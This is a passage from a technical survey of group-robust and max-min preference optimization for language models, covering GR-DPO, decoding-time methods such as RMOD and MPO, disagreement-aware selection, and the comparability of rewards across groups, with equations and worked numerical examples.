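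The bound also grows as the smallest group's share of the data shrinks, in proportion to $\sqrt{N/N_{\min}}$. With two groups of equal size, $N/N_{\min}$ is 2. If one group has only 1% of the data, the ratio is 100, and the same guarantee takes 50 times as many rounds. The correction for group size removes the bias against small groups but makes the updates noisier. It also doesn't prevent overfitting to a small group's few comparisons. Sagawa and colleagues counter overfitting by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tune. On a bird photograph task, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered overall accuracy by 3 points.

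GR-IPO replaces the logistic loss with the squared loss of IPO:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_g,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\left[\left(h_\pi(x_g,y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as $h_\pi$ grows. If people have judged each pair only once, DPO can therefore push the probability of the losing response towards zero, however close the choice was. The IPO loss is lowest when $h_\pi = 1/(2\beta)$. For a log-linear policy and fixed group weights, the best parameters solve a weighted linear regression, which has an explicit formula.

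### Adding the group's name to the prompt

MaxMin-RLHF trains one policy that answers everyone in the same way. The classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues also make predictions without knowing an example's group. GR-DPO instead includes the group's name in the prompt, so its policy, which Ramesh and colleagues call "group conditioned", can give different groups different answers to the same question. The worst-case rule therefore has a different effect in GR-DPO.

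The reason is clearest in a result that Ramesh and colleagues prove to show that two ways of deriving the GR-DPO loss agree. The result concerns the policy that maximizes the lowest value across groups, where a group's value is its expected reward minus the KL penalty. When the prompt names the group, this policy can be the same as in ordinary, non-robust training, namely the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r(x_g,y)/\beta}$, with no group weights. Each group's value depends only on how the policy answers prompts that name that group, so one policy can be optimal for every group at once. That policy then maximizes the lowest value, the average and every other weighted sum.

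The earlier example shows the difference. In it, 80% of annotators prefer response 1 with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer it with probability 0.1. The next table gives each group's DPO loss at the exact optimum. The fitted gap is the policy's implied reward for response 1 minus its implied reward for response 2.

| Policy | Training objective | Fitted gap | Majority loss | Minority loss |
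| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same answers for everyone | Average loss | 1.05 | 0.41 | 1.24 |
| Same answers for everyone | Worst-group loss | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Group's name in the prompt | Either | 2.20 for the majority, −2.20 for the minority | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When one policy has to respond to every group in the same way, the worst-case objective improves results for the minority by making them worse for the majority. If the prompt names the group, the policy can respond differently to each one, so this trade-off is unnecessary. Given enough capacity and data, training on the average loss would then reach the same policy as training on the worst-case loss.

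In practice, the groups share the parameters of a network with limited capacity, some groups supply few comparisons, and some preferences are harder to learn. The robust weights direct more training to groups that lag behind for these reasons. Ramesh and colleagues therefore expect no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. They also warn that raising the worst group's performance can lower the average, and offer a parameter to control this trade-off.

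Such a policy works as intended only if the prompt contains the group's name at deployment. When the groups are topics, such as mathematics and physics, the question itself usually makes the group clear. When they are groups of people, someone has to supply the name, and naming the group may worsen the answer for a person whose tastes differ from the group's.

### Synthetic tests

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on two artificial groups, with eight possible responses and 300 comparisons. They compared GR-DPO and GR-IPO with ordinary DPO and IPO, and with importance sampling, which weights each comparison inversely to the size of its group. They averaged each result over 20 runs. They measured the highest group loss on new comparisons and the highest group reward error. A group's reward error is the reward it loses by getting the response that the trained parameters rate highest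 instead of the best one.

They tried three kinds of imbalance:

- When the groups differed only in size (80% and 20%), importance sampling did almost as well as the robust methods.
- When the groups had equal sizes but one was harder to learn, importance sampling was identical to ordinary training, and the robust methods had lower worst-group losses.
- When the groups differed in both respects, the robust methods had a clear advantage over both alternatives in loss and in reward error.

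In the main version of this test, both groups have the same reward for every response. Each response has four features, which come in a different order for each group. The true reward parameters are (1, 3, 1, 3) for one group and (3, 1, 3, 1) for the other, and the different feature orders cancel out this difference. But the policy uses one list of four parameters for both groups, and no single list reproduces both groups' rewards. The groups therefore compete for the policy's limited capacity, which is the kind of problem the robust weights can address.

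In another version, the two groups had different true rewards but the same features, so the policy could not respond to them differently. When one group was also harder to learn, GR-DPO still had the lowest worst-case reward error. GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but a higher reward error, so a lower worst-group loss does not guarantee better responses for the worst-off group. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the higher error to overfitting.

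### Survey answers from five countries

For their test on human data, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, the survey questions that Srewa and colleagues later used. The groups were five countries (Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan), with 309 to 712 questions each. Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country. The winning response was that country's most popular answer, and the losing response was another option picked at random. The researchers first trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, to give the most popular answers, then trained it further with either IPO or GR-IPO. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

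GR-IPO did better on both worst-group measures and narrowed the differences between countries. In Ramesh and colleagues' plots, the worst-served country has an accuracy of roughly 70 to 75% and a loss of roughly 1,600 to 2,000. Accuracy here is how often the trained policy ranks the winning answer above the losing one. The losses are large because $\beta$ is 0.01, which makes the target for $h_\pi$ 50. Before this stage of training, the policy has $h_\pi=0$ and a loss of 2,500 for every country, so both methods ended well short of the target.

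GR-IPO gave more weight to the two countries that did worst, the second and the fifth. If the numbering follows the order in which the countries are listed, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan has the most data of all. In that case, importance sampling would have lowered the weight of both. This supports the argument for basing weights on loss rather than group size, although Ramesh and colleagues did not include importance sampling in this test.

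The gain in accuracy is small compared with the uncertainty. The test set was a tenth of the data, which leaves about 71 questions for Japan. An accuracy of 72% on so few questions has a standard error of about 5 points. Repeating the training with new seeds does not reduce this error if the test questions stay the same. The two methods also differed in more than their weights. GR-IPO used twice IPO's learning rate, and its schedule followed the worst country's validation loss, while IPO's followed the average loss.

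The set-up also contains little of the disagreement that motivates max-min training. The prompt names the country, so a policy can give Nigerian answers for Nigeria and Japanese answers for Japan. Within each country, the most popular answer is always treated as the preferred one, even if its lead is small. The experiment therefore tests whether a model learns each country's most popular opinion equally well, but not how to serve minorities within a country or people who disagree but have to share the same answers.

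### Groups whose members disagree

Real comparisons from one group often contradict each other, and this causes the main problem with minimizing the largest loss. If the members of a group prefer response 1 with probability $p$, the lowest expected loss that any policy can achieve on that pair is

$$L^*=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

This is 0.325 for $p=0.9$ and 0.693 for an even split. A large network can get below these values on the training data by memorizing individual choices, but not on new comparisons.

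Suppose one group is evenly split on every pair and another prefers response 1 with probability 0.9. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so $h_\pi$ is zero and both groups have a loss of 0.693. The split group's loss cannot go any lower, so neither can the largest group loss. The reference policy is therefore already optimal under the GR-DPO objective, even though training could cut the other group's loss by more than half.

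The policy would still learn something at first, since both groups start with positive weight. But as soon as the consistent group's loss falls, weight moves to the split group, which gains nothing from the extra weight. If the consistent group's loss stays at 0.5 and the step size is 0.5, its weight falls from 50% to 28% in ten updates and to below 1% in fifty. How much the policy learns from the consistent group before then depends on how fast the weights change.

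GR-IPO has the same problem. With $\beta=0.01$, the lowest possible loss is 2,500 for an evenly split group and 900 for a group that prefers response 1 with probability 0.9. The problem did not arise in the GlobalOpinionQA test because each question had only one winning answer per country.

Less extreme differences are probably common. Coste and colleagues reported that annotators typically agree with each other 60 to 75% of the time. If all pairs were equally contested, 60% agreement would imply a minimum loss of 0.59, and 75% agreement a minimum of 0.42. A group at the lower end of this range could look worse off than one at the upper end even when the policy is already as good as possible for the first group.

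A group can have a high loss without being badly served by the policy. If its members find two responses equally good, they will choose between them at random. This makes the lowest achievable loss as high as it can be, but both responses serve them equally well. A group can also be evenly split because half of its members strongly prefer one response and half the other. Either response then serves half of the group badly, but putting more weight on the group cannot help, because the policy's input includes only the group's name, not which half a member belongs to.

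### Measuring loss above each group's minimum

The remedy is to compare groups by their excess loss, the amount by which a group's loss exceeds the lowest loss that the model could achieve for that group alone:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\big[L_g(\pi)-L_g^*\big].$$

Agarwal and Zhang proposed this objective in 2022 for prediction problems in general. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to groups of patients with different medical tests on record, where some outcomes are harder to predict simply because less information is available. For every group, an excess loss of zero means that this kind of model cannot do better.

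In the example, the split group starts with an excess loss of zero and the consistent group with 0.37. The weight now moves to the consistent group, which can benefit from it. If the prompt includes the group's name, both excess losses can reach zero. If the policy has to treat the two groups alike, its best compromise is to predict that response 1 wins 72% of the time, which leaves each group 0.10 above its minimum. Minimizing the largest ordinary loss would give a prediction of 50%, which puts the split group at its minimum but leaves the consistent group 0.37 above its own.

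Classification experiments provide some support. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) reports that when different amounts of noise were added to different groups in the celebrity photographs, methods that minimize the largest excess loss did better than group DRO by that measure. Without the added noise, the paper's new method did slightly worse than group DRO.

The main difficulty is that $L_g^*$ is unknown in advance. A developer can estimate it by training a separate policy for each group, but this adds a training run per group, and the estimate is least reliable for small groups. A policy trained on few comparisons usually predicts new ones poorly, which makes the group's minimum loss look higher than it is. The excess loss then looks too small, and the group gets too little weight. Measuring the loss on the training data instead risks the opposite error, because the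 policy may memorize those comparisons and make the minimum look too low.

*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduces Group Distributional Preference Optimization, which trains a policy to reproduce the disagreement within a group. The method estimates how common different beliefs are in the group and trains the policy to express them in those proportions. It then trains on the preferences that go with each belief. The policy can therefore meet its target even when a group is evenly split, whereas under GR-DPO that group's loss would stay high. But because the policy varies its answers to represent the whole group, an individual member may still get an answer that suits someone else.

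### Later group-robust methods

The most direct successor, *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), describes its method as protection at three levels. The method gives more weight to groups with high losses, as GR-DPO does, makes small adversarial changes to the numerical representation of each prompt, and allows for some preference labels being wrong. If up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels could be wrong, with $\rho$ below one half, the reward gap with the lowest worst-case loss is $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$. This is about 2.9 for $\rho=0.05$, while ordinary DPO would keep enlarging the gap.

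Jian and Yang tested each part separately on a dataset about emotions. They sorted the examples into six groups by text similarity and changed the groups' proportions between training and testing. The table shows worst-group accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| DPO | 76.2 |
| TPO, group weights only | 76.8 |
| TPO, prompt changes only | 80.4 |
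| TPO, all three levels | 81.7 |

Group weights alone, the version closest to GR-DPO, hardly improved on DPO, and on LLaMA-3.2-1B both methods scored 83.4%. Most of the benefit on the Qwen model came from changing the prompts, which does not depend on the groups. This is weak evidence against using group weights for people who disagree, because the groups here are clusters of similar text, not sets of people with different tastes.

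TPO also limits how far the weights can move from the groups' shares of the training data. With a limit of 0.1, a group with 1% of the data cannot have a weight above 0.11. The limit reduces the damage from a group whose loss stays high, but it also reduces the protection for a small minority. GR-DPO has no such limit and can put nearly all the weight on a group of any size.

Other researchers have used GR-DPO with groups unrelated to annotators' identities, or without measuring the worst group's performance. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 models to answer questions about European financial regulation. Of the four training methods they compared, GR-DPO and ordinary DPO produced the most accurate citations. Their main results are averages over 100 test questions, so they don't show whether any group did badly.

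Related methods do not use group labels. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) minimizes the highest DPO loss over all mixes of prompts within a fixed distance of the training mix. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* does the same for shifts in preferences, and *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) extends the approach to online training, where the policy generates new responses as it learns. These methods suit a developer who expects future users to differ somewhat from the annotators but does not know how. They are less useful for protecting a known minority. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, a population consisting only of that minority is very far from the training mix, and the worst-case mix can also put its weight on unusual or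 mislabeled comparisons from any annotator.

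## Applying the worst case at decoding time or by combining trained models

MaxMin-RLHF and GR-DPO both fix the list of groups or objectives before training starts. A developer who later adds an objective or replaces a faulty reward model has to train the policy again, and every MaxMin-RLHF run has to keep all the reward models in memory. Developers can instead leave the language model unchanged and apply the worst-case rule during decoding, or combine existing models. Most work on these two approaches concerns objectives such as helpfulness and safety, not groups of people.

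Developers who use weighted sums have the same problem in a worse form. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that there are usually fewer than five objectives but no limit to the weightings users might want. They train one model per objective and mix the models' predictions using the weights the user picks. In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) keep one frozen model and add a small adapter for each objective to score possible continuations. Changing the objectives or their weights then takes 0.05 milliseconds. With both methods, someone still has to choose the weights.

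### Robust Multi-Objective Decoding

Son and colleagues solve for the weights during generation, in a method called Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD). Reward models score complete responses, but the method has to make choices when an answer is only half written. Son and colleagues therefore train a value function for each objective $g$, which predicts the final reward if the reference policy writes the rest:

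$$V_g(x,y_{\text{partial}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r_g(x,y)\mid y \text{ begins with } y_{\text{partial}}\big].$$

A small network built on GPT-2 Large, with one output per objective, learns to predict a response's final scores from every point in the response. Its training data consists of 4 to 16 responses per prompt, sampled from the reference policy and scored with the reward models. Adding a new objective requires training only this network, which took about eight hours per pass through the data on one GPU.

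To write an answer, RMOD repeats four steps:

1. Sample $K$ candidate blocks $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of $B$ tokens each from the reference policy. Both numbers are 16 in the main experiments.
2. Predict the final reward for every candidate and every objective.
3. Find the worst-case weights for these candidates,

$$w^*=\arg\min_{w\in\Delta}\;\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_g w_g V_g(z_k)\Big).$$

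4. Keep the candidate with the highest weighted value and continue from there.

The weights follow the formula derived earlier for the max-min objective, with $\lambda=1/\beta$. In an example with three candidates and $\lambda=1$, the worst-case weights are 0.15 on helpfulness and 0.85 on harmlessness, which has the lower average.

| Candidate | Predicted helpfulness | Predicted harmlessness | Value with equal weights | Value with worst-case weights |
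| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.03 |

Equal weights favour A and RMOD keeps B, although C has the highest minimum. The exact solution is a lottery over all three candidates that gives both objectives an expected reward of 1.07, but RMOD always keeps the top candidate instead of sampling. The next block can correct the imbalance, because the predicted helpfulness of the answer is low after B and the weights move towards helpfulness.

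### What lambda does

A larger $\lambda$ means a weaker KL penalty. Son and colleagues tested values from 0.1 to 10 on dialogues where harmlessness had the lower reward. RMOD behaved much like decoding with equal weights at low values and put nearly all the weight on harmlessness at high values.

The exact solution can do the opposite, as the earlier three-response example showed. With the candidates above, the weight on helpfulness should be 0 when $\lambda$ is below about 0.65 and rise to 0.40 at $\lambda=10$. The difference probably comes from the approximate solver, which starts from equal weights and makes a limited number of updates. The updates grow with $\lambda$, so at low values the weights stay close to equal.

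The published update also multiplies each objective's predicted reward by its current weight, so the weights settle where these products are equal, not the rewards themselves. If every candidate scored 1 for one objective and 3 for the other, the worst-case weights would be 1 and 0, but the update would approach 0.75 and 0.25. If the experiments used this formula, they tested a softened version of the worst case, in which $\lambda$ controls where the weights fall between equal weighting and full weight on the lowest objective.

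### A minimum for each block

The max-min objective compares rewards averaged over all prompts, whereas RMOD finds new weights for every block of every answer. RMOD would therefore choose the equal answers in the earlier example with two questions, as the prompt-level minimum does. As an answer gets longer, its final rewards depend less on the text still to come, so the predicted rewards approach them. RMOD thus moves from something like a minimum for each prompt towards a minimum for each response, which suits an objective such as safety.

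*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies a minimum to people more directly. It describes a search that writes one statement on behalf of several people, at each step keeping the partial statements whose lowest score across those people is highest. This rule doesn't require solving for weights, and it would keep C in the example above.

Which objective counts as lowest depends on the scales of the reward models. Karmakar and colleagues show that, with fixed weights, an objective's influence is its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. They correct for this by standardizing the scores within each batch of candidates. The same correction would make a worst-case method ineffective, because every objective would then have an average of zero and none could be identified as the lowest on average. On one dataset, Son and colleagues instead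 standardize with averages from the training data, which preserves differences between prompts.

### How well RMOD works

All the experiments use Gemma 2 2B as the reference policy. The most detailed results are for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The next table compares RMOD with the same decoding method under equal weights, a distilled version described below, and two policies trained with equal weight on both objectives. A response counts as a win if the lower of GPT-4o's two scores for it is higher than the lower of its two scores for the reference policy's response.

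| Method | Worst-case reward | Wins (%) | KL divergence | Seconds per 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMOD | 1.27 | 59.1 | at most 27.7 | 3.28 |
| Decoding with equal weights | 1.12 | 57.6 | at most 28.1 | 3.14 |
| Distilled RMOD | 1.00 | 57.9 | 8.5 | 0.32 |
| Group Relative Policy Optimization | 0.78 | 54.6 | 336 | 0.32 |
| DPO | 0.39 | 52.8 | 0.6 | 0.32 |

RMOD clearly improves on equal weights when scored by the reward models. The GPT-4o win rates are weaker evidence of an improvement because, with 1,024 prompts, each has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is also the size of RMOD's lead. The two trained policies are weak baselines because one moved extremely far from the reference policy and the other hardly moved. Mixing or averaging separately trained models also gave a lower worst-case reward than decoding with equal weights.

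Son and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among complete responses, which removes any error from the value functions. Choosing the response with the highest minimum reward out of 16 won 52.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the highest average. Choosing by helpfulness alone won 58.5%, nearly as often as RMOD. They attribute the minimum's poor result to overoptimization of the harmlessness reward model, and choosing by harmlessness alone did even worse, at 51.1%. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes overoptimization as a general weakness of best-of-N selection with a learned reward model. The minimum protected against such errors in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues because five models scored the same quality. In Son and colleagues' experiment, each quality has only one reward model, so a minimum that mostly follows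 the harmlessness score also reproduces that model's errors.

The reward scores can be odd. In one published example, both RMOD and equal-weight decoding refused a request for a bad word, but RMOD's refusal got a helpfulness reward of 1.52, higher than the reward for its useful answer to another prompt.

Choosing block by block needs fewer candidates. With 4 candidates per 16-token block, the worst-case reward was 0.95, compared with 0.80 when choosing among 16 full 256-token responses. But it also moves the policy further from the reference policy. With 2 candidates per short block, the upper bound on the KL divergence is about the same as with 16 full responses, and the worst-case reward was only 0.68.

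The second dataset, UltraFeedback, had five objectives: safety, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Equal weights improved the other objectives to the detriment of safety, which had the lowest reward. RMOD raised the lowest reward more than the baselines did at four of the five block sizes tested. Son and colleagues describe the resulting loss on the other objectives as small. When they left safety out, RMOD scored higher than equal weights on all four remaining objectives. This is surprising because equal weights should maximize the average. Either the value functions mispredict, or choosing the best block at each step does not lead to the best complete answer.

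With the ValuePrism dataset, the model commented on a situation in one sentence, and the rewards measured support for up to ten values, such as autonomy, compassion and the right to life. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights for every number of values, but both methods did worse with ten values than with a few. Adding an objective can lower a policy's minimum reward but never raise it, so some decline is unavoidable.

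### What it costs to run

Solving for the weights makes RMOD about 4.5% slower than decoding with equal weights. Sampling and scoring 16 candidates for each block adds more time, making both methods about ten times slower than ordinary generation. Choosing among 16 complete responses takes 1.0 seconds per 100 tokens, less than a third of RMOD's time.

To avoid this slowdown, Son and colleagues used RMOD to answer 16,000 prompts and trained the reference model to imitate the answers. The distilled model runs at normal speed and keeps most of the improvement. But it loses the flexibility that motivated decoding-time methods, because changing the objectives now requires generating new answers and training again.

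### MPO: mixing policies trained for one objective

RMOD needs reward models to train its value functions. Wang and colleagues start instead from one policy $\pi_k$ per objective, trained separately with DPO or another standard method. As the derivation of DPO showed, the log-probabilities of such a policy contain its reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Adding up weighted rewards therefore amounts to multiplying the policies:

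$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k}.$$

A response cannot get a high probability if any policy with substantial weight makes it very unlikely. The weights again minimize the average of $\log Z_w(x)$, but over all prompts rather than block by block as in RMOD. To find them, Wang and colleagues start with equal weights and apply the earlier exponential update, each time using a new prompt and 40 responses from the reference policy. They then average the weights over all the updates. This stage requires no reinforcement learning.

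MPO does not optimize quite the same objective as MaxMin-RLHF. Before taking the minimum, Wang and colleagues subtract from each reward the best score, reward minus KL penalty, that the objective could reach on that prompt. With this change, the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi\;\max_k\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

MPO therefore looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where an objective's regret is the gap between its value under that policy and the best value it could reach. If one policy gives a response with probability 0.9 and another gives it with probability 0.2, MPO's policy gives it with probability 0.58, where both regrets are equal. An objective that scores low under every policy no longer dominates the result. Subtracting from the best value cancels a constant added to a reward but not a change of scale, so doubling one objective's rewards would still change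 the result.

The earlier comparison with MaxMin-RLHF gave only the lowest win rates against the untrained model, but the full results for Qwen 2.5 7B also cover the other objectives.

| $\beta$ | Method | Helpful (%) | Harmless (%) | Humorous (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 |
| 0.1 | Averaged parameters | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
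| 0.1 | Policy for that objective alone | 53.5 | 61.2 | 56.5 |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| 0.5 | Averaged parameters | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | Policy for that objective alone | 56.1 | 54.3 | 62.2 |

At $\beta=0.5$, MPO does much better than MaxMin-RLHF on helpfulness, scores less than a point lower on harmlessness, and stays within about 5 points of each specialized policy. At $\beta=0.1$, the case for MPO is weak because averaging the models' parameters gives a minimum only 1.5 points lower and scores 6.3 and 2.3 points higher on the other two objectives. The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF is also flawed because, as noted earlier, the two methods learned from different data.

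Wang and colleagues say that MPO needs much less computation than MaxMin-RLHF, but they give no timings. MaxMin-RLHF uses one reinforcement learning run with several reward models to produce one policy. MPO needs a less compute-intensive training run for each objective and a search for the weights, but every policy with positive weight then has to process every token during generation. Memory use also grows with the number of policies, although developers can reduce it by storing each one as an adapter on a shared model. MPO therefore uses less computation in training but more for each answer, so which method needs less overall depends on how much people use the model. Reward models need not add much computation either. In this experiment, those for helpfulness and harmlessness were based on GPT-2 Large, which is far smaller than the policy.

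Mixing the predictions of separately trained policies most clearly saves work when the objectives change, because a developer can train one new policy, keep the existing ones and solve for the weights again. Averaging the policies' parameters makes updates just as easy, and the averaged model runs as fast as a single policy. However, Shi and colleagues prove that averaging does not in general produce the best policy for a weighted sum of objectives. In their test with three equally weighted objectives, mixing predictions token by token gave a 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging parameters.

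### DARC: penalizing disagreement

Decoding methods can also use several scores to avoid responses that people disagree about. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses among complete candidate responses, each with ratings $R_1,\dots,R_n$ from several people. Its main rule picks the response with the highest $V=-\tau\log\big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-R_i/\tau}\big)$. This is the same compromise between the average and the minimum that Hahami and colleagues apply to ensembles of reward models. The paper calls the average rating minus $V$ the risk premium, and a developer can cap it or subtract a multiple of it. A third variant picks the response with the smallest standard deviation among those whose $V$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best.

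These rules can give different results from a minimum, as an example with five raters and $\tau=2$ shows.

| Response | Ratings | Average | Lowest | $V$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 8, 8, 8, 8, 4 | 7.2 | 4 | 6.35 |
| E | 5.9 from everyone | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.90 |
| F | 6, 6, 6, 6, 10 | 6.8 | 6 | 6.38 |

The formula for $V$ ranks D above E, although one rater strongly dislikes D, because the other four raters count too. A minimum ranks E above D. With a margin of 0.5, the third variant picks E even though every rater prefers F, because all three responses qualify and E has no disagreement. A minimum would never pick E over F here, because it penalizes low ratings but not disagreement itself. DARC also has no groups, so the influence of a minority's ratings depends partly on how many of the raters belong to it.

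Zou and colleagues tested the method on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, using some raters' scores to choose responses and other raters' scores to evaluate them. Compared with choosing the response with the highest average score, the third variant raised the average rating from 7.56 to 8.08 and reduced the standard deviation between raters from 0.67 to 0.55. The average for the worst tenth of prompts rose from 6.73 to 7.62. The gain was largest, at 1.04 points, in the fifth of prompts where people disagreed most, and was 0.13 points in the fifth where they disagreed least.

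Penalizing disagreement improved the average, probably because an average of a few widely varying ratings is unreliable, so the response that appears best is often one that the first raters happened to overrate. The results therefore support caution about uncertain averages, but they do not show whether the least satisfied raters benefited.

Few developers have several human ratings for every candidate. As a substitute, Zou and colleagues reword each response several times and measure how much a reward model's score changes. This added 1.5% to the running time with 4 rewordings and 3.2% with 16, on top of the time needed to generate the candidates. The size of the score change has a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after adjusting for average score and length. It can help a developer find contested prompts, but it measures how sensitive a reward model is to wording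 and cannot identify who would be dissatisfied or why.

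## Whether rewards can be compared between groups

Taking the minimum reward across groups requires comparing one group's reward with another's. This comparison makes sense only if both rewards have the same unit and zero point. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, although the number is lower. The worked examples so far assumed a common scale, but preference pairs do not provide one.

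### What preference pairs leave open

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the choices that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the more general result that adding any function $c(x)$ of the prompt also leaves them unchanged. If $r_u(x,y)$ fits the minority's choices, $r_u(x,y)+c(x)$ fits them equally well, and no amount of data can distinguish the two.

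Adding a prompt-dependent constant $c(x)$ to the reward does not change the best policy in ordinary RLHF, because it shifts the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, $\mathbb{E}_x[c(x)]$. The same is true for a weighted sum of rewards with fixed weights. But a max-min objective compares expected rewards between groups, so adding a constant to one group's reward can change which group counts as worst off.

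The level of a trained reward model's outputs is largely arbitrary, because adding a constant to all outputs for a prompt does not change the training loss. The max-min objective needs these constants to be right only on average over prompts for each group, but taking a minimum for each prompt requires them to be right on every prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that rewards under different prompts are not guaranteed to share a common scale.

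The unit is also open. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) writes the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale $s$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{s}\right).$$

Choices depend only on the ratio of the reward difference to the noise scale $s$, so developers set $s=1$ and fit the reward. If one group's true noise scale is one half, its fitted rewards are twice as large as its true rewards. For a true difference of 1, its members choose the better response 88% of the time, instead of 73% at $s=1$, and the fitted difference is 2.

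Such a group may care more, but its members may also read more carefully or be more alike. In the earlier pooling example, each person's choices corresponded to a reward gap of 2.20 in one direction or the other, but the gap fitted to the mixed population was only 1.05. A group whose members disagree will therefore tend to get smaller fitted rewards than a united one, even if they care just as much.

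### How much the scale matters

In the earlier example with three responses, the majority's rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0.6, and the minority's are 0, 1 and 0.5. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy gives C with probability 10/11 and B with probability 1/11, and each group's expected reward is 0.545.

Adding 0.5 to every minority reward leaves all the minority's predicted choices unchanged. Its rewards become 0.5, 1.5 and 1. The minority now appears better off than the majority under C, so the policy mixes in A, the majority's favourite. If C has probability $p$ and A has probability $1-p$, the majority's reward is $1-0.4p$ and the minority's apparent reward is $0.5+0.5p$. These are equal at $p=5/9$, so the policy gives C with probability 5/9 and A with probability 4/9. On the original scale, the minority's expected reward falls from 0.545 to 0.278, while the majority's rises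 to 0.778.

Doubling the minority's rewards has a similar effect. The policy gives C with probability 5/7 and A with probability 2/7, which leaves the minority with a true reward of 0.357. If the rewards doubled because the minority chose more consistently, that consistency has lowered its true reward. Doubling harms the minority here because all the rewards are zero or above, so doubling them makes the group look better off. If the zero point were above all the rewards, doubling them would make the group look worse off and move the policy in its favour.

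### Four possible repairs

To make rewards comparable between groups, developers can standardize them, subtract the reference policy's reward, use regret, or replace rewards with win rates. The table applies each method to the example, with a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time. Each cell lists the majority's expected reward, then the minority's, both on the original scale.

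| What the rule compares | Original rewards | Minority's rewards plus 0.5 | Minority's rewards doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 0.545, 0.545 | 0.778, 0.278 | 0.714, 0.357 |
| Standardized reward | 0.564, 0.530 | 0.564, 0.530 | 0.564, 0.530 |
| Gain over the reference policy | 0.564, 0.530 | 0.564, 0.530 | 0.575, 0.521 |
| Regret | 0.545, 0.545 | 0.545, 0.545 | 0.375, 0.688 |
| Win rate against the reference policy | 0.564, 0.530 | 0.564, 0.530 | 0.573, 0.523 |

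**Standardizing** means subtracting a group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) standardizes fitted Bradley–Terry scores among attempts at the same software task, because the scores have no shared scale across tasks. For groups of users, the average and standard deviation must come from a fixed set of responses, such as samples from the reference policy, because standardizing within each new batch would hide which group is worst off. The standard deviation should also measure variation among responses to the same prompt, because rewards can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and differences between these constants would inflate a standard deviation computed across all prompts.

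Standardizing is the only one of the four that removes both problems, and it does this by assuming that the groups have equally much at stake. If the minority's true rewards were 0, 0.1 and 0.05, so that it hardly cared which response it got, the standardized solution would be the same. The result also depends on which responses the reference policy produces. A few responses that one group finds terrible would increase that group's standard deviation and shrink the differences between its standardized rewards for the other responses.

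**Subtracting the reference policy's reward** makes the worst-off group the one that has gained least from training. Any constant added to a group's reward cancels. The unit still matters, though only slightly in this example. A more serious objection is that each group's progress is measured from a starting point that may itself be unfair. Suppose the reference policy almost always gives A, so the majority starts near 1 and the minority near 0. Any substantial move to B or C is then a loss for the majority, so the policy with the highest minimum gain still gives A almost all the time.

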